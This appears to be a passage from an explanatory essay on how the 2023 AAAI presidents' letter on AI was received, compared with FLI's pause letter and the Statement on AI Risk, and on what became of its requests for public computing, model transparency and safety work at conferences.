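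Another reason to doubt that a six-month halt in 2023 would have changed much is that OpenAI, the leading laboratory, might have complied with little disruption to its plans. In mid-April of that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

FLI later dropped the fixed period. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported on FLI's campaign to ban developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. Ending a halt when certain conditions are met makes more sense than fixing its length in advance, although someone would still have to decide when scientists had reached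 a consensus.

A company that stopped by itself would only partly test FLI's 2023 proposal. It would choose its own terms, and its competitors could use the time to move ahead. FLI wanted every leading laboratory to stop together to prevent such a lead.

A joint pause would be a much better test if the companies said beforehand what they meant to finish and let inspectors into their data centres. Observers could see whether anyone cheated, whether the safety work got done, and whether the next models arrived later by roughly the length of the pause or companies made up the time by training faster afterwards. Researchers could study verification before any pause by having a company run both large training jobs and ordinary work, then asking inspectors to use power consumption and chip records to tell which is which.

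## How the letter was received and what became of its requests

The presidents' letter received little attention. Journalists usually mentioned it in a single sentence in an article about something else, and writers on AI safety and AI ethics seem to have published almost nothing for or against it.

The letter probably reached its largest audience through a *New York Times* article of 1 May 2023, which reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Pyle, who summarised the news for technology executives in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, described FLI's call for a moratorium and then wrote that AAAI "also warned of the risks of AI", adding that 19 current and former leaders had released a letter. Hinton had signed neither FLI's letter nor AAAI's.

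Pyle made a minor error in dating the presidents' letter to March instead of April, but the word "warned" is more misleading. The presidents had promised a balanced perspective, and they wrote about 120 words on AI's benefits and fewer than 50 listing its risks. An executive who read only Pyle's summary would reasonably have concluded that AAAI's leaders were backing FLI. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown more accurately described the letter as a call for collaboration on both the promise and the risks of AI.

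People who worried about AI risk had little to say about the letter either. On one forum where they gather, someone who had posted about the pause letter added a link to the presidents' letter without comment. Readers there argued about FLI's timing and Elon Musk's motives, so their comments don't show what they thought of the presidents' letter.

Horvitz's interview with *Fortune* did get some coverage, but as a reply to Musk. Jackson, in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer says there's no need for a pause*, put Musk's name in the full headline and built the story around the disagreement. By the end of May, *Fortune* itself was calling the pause letter "That A.I. Open Letter" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*), as if there had been only one. Meyer quoted Kriti Sharma of Thomson Reuters, who wanted a framework that reduced AI's risks while opening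 up its opportunities. The presidents had proposed much the same thing eight weeks earlier, but Meyer didn't mention them.

The letter's mildness probably explains most of this. FLI invited the public to sign, so thousands of people had to decide whether they agreed, and it asked companies for something definite that they could refuse. The presidents published only their own names, and their requests were too vague for companies to have to accept or refuse them. They may still have had some influence in private, since several of them advised governments, including Horvitz, who sat on President Biden's council of science advisers. But that influence would have come from their positions, and any effect of the letter would be very hard to separate from it.

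### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published its Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, it called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told *Fortune* that people might object to small details in a longer text. The Center also wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and to show them how many others shared their fears.

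At least three of the 19 AAAI presidents signed the Statement: Horvitz, Selman and Mackworth. Selman and Mackworth had now signed all three of that spring's texts, while Horvitz signed the two that did not ask for a pause. Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, is not among the several hundred names that the Center displays. That isn't evidence that Rossi disagreed, because people may not sign a statement for many reasons, including never having seen it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the Statement should have avoided the false names that appeared on FLI's letter.

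Selman and Mackworth's signatures are easy to understand, since both had already signed a letter that raised the issue of loss of control. Horvitz's is more surprising, because he had seemed little worried about it in the *Fortune* interview a month earlier.

The Statement contained no policies, so someone could sign it and still think, without strictly contradicting themselves, that research and regulation of applications were the right response. Horvitz and Dietterich had also argued years before, in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*, that even a small and distant risk deserves work. The Statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who worried mainly about misuse could have had engineered diseases in mind. Horvitz later worked on stopping people from using AI to design toxic proteins.

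Still, asking colleagues to keep studying a remote risk is much weaker than ranking it with nuclear war. Horvitz may have become more worried during May, or may have thought extinction so bad that even a small chance of it should be a priority. The second explanation fits Horvitz's earlier writing. Either way, the presidents' letter was a poor guide to what some of its signatories feared. A politician who read it in April would have learned about errors, bias and jobs, but would not have guessed that at least three signatories would publicly endorse a warning about extinction before the summer.

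The Statement was much more prominent than the presidents' letter, partly because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Meyer suspected that its lack of detail attracted them, since it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. A similar criticism could be made of the presidents' letter, which a company could welcome without changing its plans. But the presidents did at least ask companies for access and transparency, whereas the Center asked them for nothing specific.

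### The 2025 panel and its survey

Rossi later organised a much larger project than the letter, the report *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). Rossi and 24 other researchers worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They held monthly calls, met in person for a day in January and wrote chapters on 17 topics, including ethics and safety, the role of universities, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Rossi announced the results at the 2025 AAAI conference as outgoing president (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025), having served a year longer than the presidents' letter had indicated.

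Eight of the 25 panel members had signed the presidents' letter: Rossi, Dietterich, Gil, Horvitz, Kambhampati, Kautz, Mackworth and Selman. The panel also included Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who had signed the pause letter, and Yoshua Bengio contributed to the chapter on AGI. The report was therefore not simply a longer version of the presidents' letter, though it carried much the same disclaimer.

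AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, with most of the rest in Asia and Europe.

The AAAI survey question closest to the 2023 dispute was whether researchers should stop work aimed at AGI until they had a way to control such systems fully, and 70% of those who answered were against stopping. This supports the presidents' decision not to call for a halt, but less strongly than it first appears, because a respondent could oppose stopping and still support a pause like the one FLI proposed. FLI had asked only for a temporary halt to training the most powerful models, while AAAI asked about halting research, and that halt might never end because full control is a very demanding condition.

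Most respondents were not enthusiastic about racing to AGI either. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on a forum about AI risk, highlighted the finding that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23% preferred the direct pursuit. AAAI also found that 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it. The majority opposed an open-ended halt but supported far more public control of the results than either the presidents or FLI had proposed.

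In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This may help explain the opposition to a halt, since people who don't expect AGI soon would see only drawbacks in banning it. It also makes the survey less useful as a guide to current opinion, because AI has advanced a great deal since early 2025, and someone who has changed their mind about scaling might also have changed their mind about a halt.

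The sample has other problems. AAAI has several thousand members, and the people who fill in a long survey may not be typical of them. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer, so those who answered the questions on AGI may have been the people with the strongest views. Slightly more than 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar number answered those on AGI, the 70% majority was only about 180 people.

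The survey did support one of the presidents' less controversial requests, which was for governments to fund research that combined technical and social questions. In the survey, 95% of respondents expressed an interest in work across disciplines, although this did not commit them to doing any.

AAAI did not ask its members about the presidents' letter, so nobody knows how many agreed with it or had even read it. A better test would be to ask a random sample of members separate questions about a six-month pause on large training runs, an indefinite halt to AGI research, access to company models, and rules for applications. The answers would show how many members, like Selman, wanted both a pause and what the presidents requested.

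The press was more interested in the forecasts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and Gizmodo's *AI experts say we're on the wrong path to achieving human-like AI* both took their headlines from the doubts about current methods. Gizmodo attributed these doubts to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, confusing the small panel with the people who answered its survey. People concerned with AI risk seem to have missed the report almost as easily as the letter, and van der Weij remarked on not having seen it posted anywhere.

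### Public computing for academics

The presidents' first request to governments was to give scientists enough resources to study large-scale models. The main US attempt to do this is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to provide researchers with computing power, data and models that their universities can't afford.

The presidents were supporting a plan that was already before the government in April 2023. Two of them, Gil and Selman, had led a 2019 roadmap for American AI research that recommended a national AI infrastructure. Congress ordered a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in a law that took effect at the start of 2021, and in January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

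In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024. Other federal agencies contributed, as did companies including Microsoft, which promised $20 million in cloud computing credits. The pilot has since supported hundreds of research projects.

The NAIRR remained much smaller than the task force had wanted. Members of Congress introduced a bill to make it permanent in 2023 and again in 2025, but the bill had not passed by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre and offered up to $35 million over five years. That is much smaller than the task force's $2.6 billion budget, though the two aren't directly comparable because the NSF money is for coordination and not for computers.

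Even the full budget might not have let universities catch up with companies. In its 2025 report, AAAI observed that AI researchers were increasingly working in corporations, where hardware was easier to get, and that this raised questions about the purpose of academic AI research. In April 2024, one of the ten priorities set out by Horvitz and colleagues had been to stop universities losing staff and promising students to industry. Researchers who move to a company gain access to a large model but may lose the freedom to publish their findings. A programme that the presidents supported but did not start partly met their request, and the gap that worried them remained two years later.

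### Transparency and access to models

OpenAI had given the presidents a good reason to ask for transparency. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, design and training data, and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

Stanford researchers and their collaborators began to measure such practices later that year with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 the following May, and fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some criteria and added companies, which may explain part of the fall, but progress was clearly not steady. IBM, Rossi's employer, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business,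 although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less at stake in the race to build the most capable model.

Governments have since made some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws go further than the presidents' request for companies to share information voluntarily. They regulate models as well as applications, which is closer to what FLI wanted. The presidents' letter probably had little influence on either law, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the California law followed a long public fight over an earlier bill.

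Access for universities has improved, but mostly not through the arrangements with companies that the presidents suggested. Some companies offered credits or small research programmes, which let scientists send questions to a model and study its answers. This is enough to test for bias or errors, but not to examine how the model works inside. The companies could also withdraw this access. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who tested their systems in good faith. The need for such a promise suggests that the presidents' request had not been met.

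Models with open weights helped academics more. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek released those of R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released those of two models that August. University researchers can now do experiments on these models that no company would have allowed on GPT-4 in 2023.

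Horvitz had opposed releasing open weights because raw models lack the controls that companies add to their products. Open weights do give criminals the same freedom as scientists. The companies also had commercial reasons for releasing them, such as attracting developers and weakening competitors. Most of academics' new access was a side effect of those decisions. They still can't inspect the most capable models from companies that keep their weights private, and those are the models whose risks matter most.

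### Safety and ethics at AAAI's conferences

The presidents had the most control over their last request, which was for AAAI and other societies to expand work on safety and ethics and include it in their main conferences. AAAI had already begun to do this. It had run a separate conference on AI, ethics and society with the Association for Computing Machinery since 2018, and its main conference in February 2023 had a special track for papers on safe and robust AI.

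A year later AAAI called the track "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI". The word "Responsible" was new and may have come from the letter, which had asked for tracks on "responsibilities and ethics". This is the most plausible sign of the letter's later influence, since the timing fits and three signatories held presidential posts in the society. But "responsible AI" was already a common phrase in 2023, and the organisers could easily have chosen it anyway.

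In 2025 AAAI added a track on AI alignment, and it kept one for its January 2026 conference. Alignment is much closer to FLI's worries than to the five risks the presidents listed. By then AAAI described ethics and safety as "central themes in all major AI conferences", but it was judging its own field, and a track shows only that organisers set aside space for a subject. Finding out whether safety research grew faster than the rest of AI would require counting accepted papers at several conferences before and after 2023. If the share of safety papers rose sooner or faster at AAAI than at conferences whose leaders had not signed anything, the presidents could reasonably claim some of the credit.
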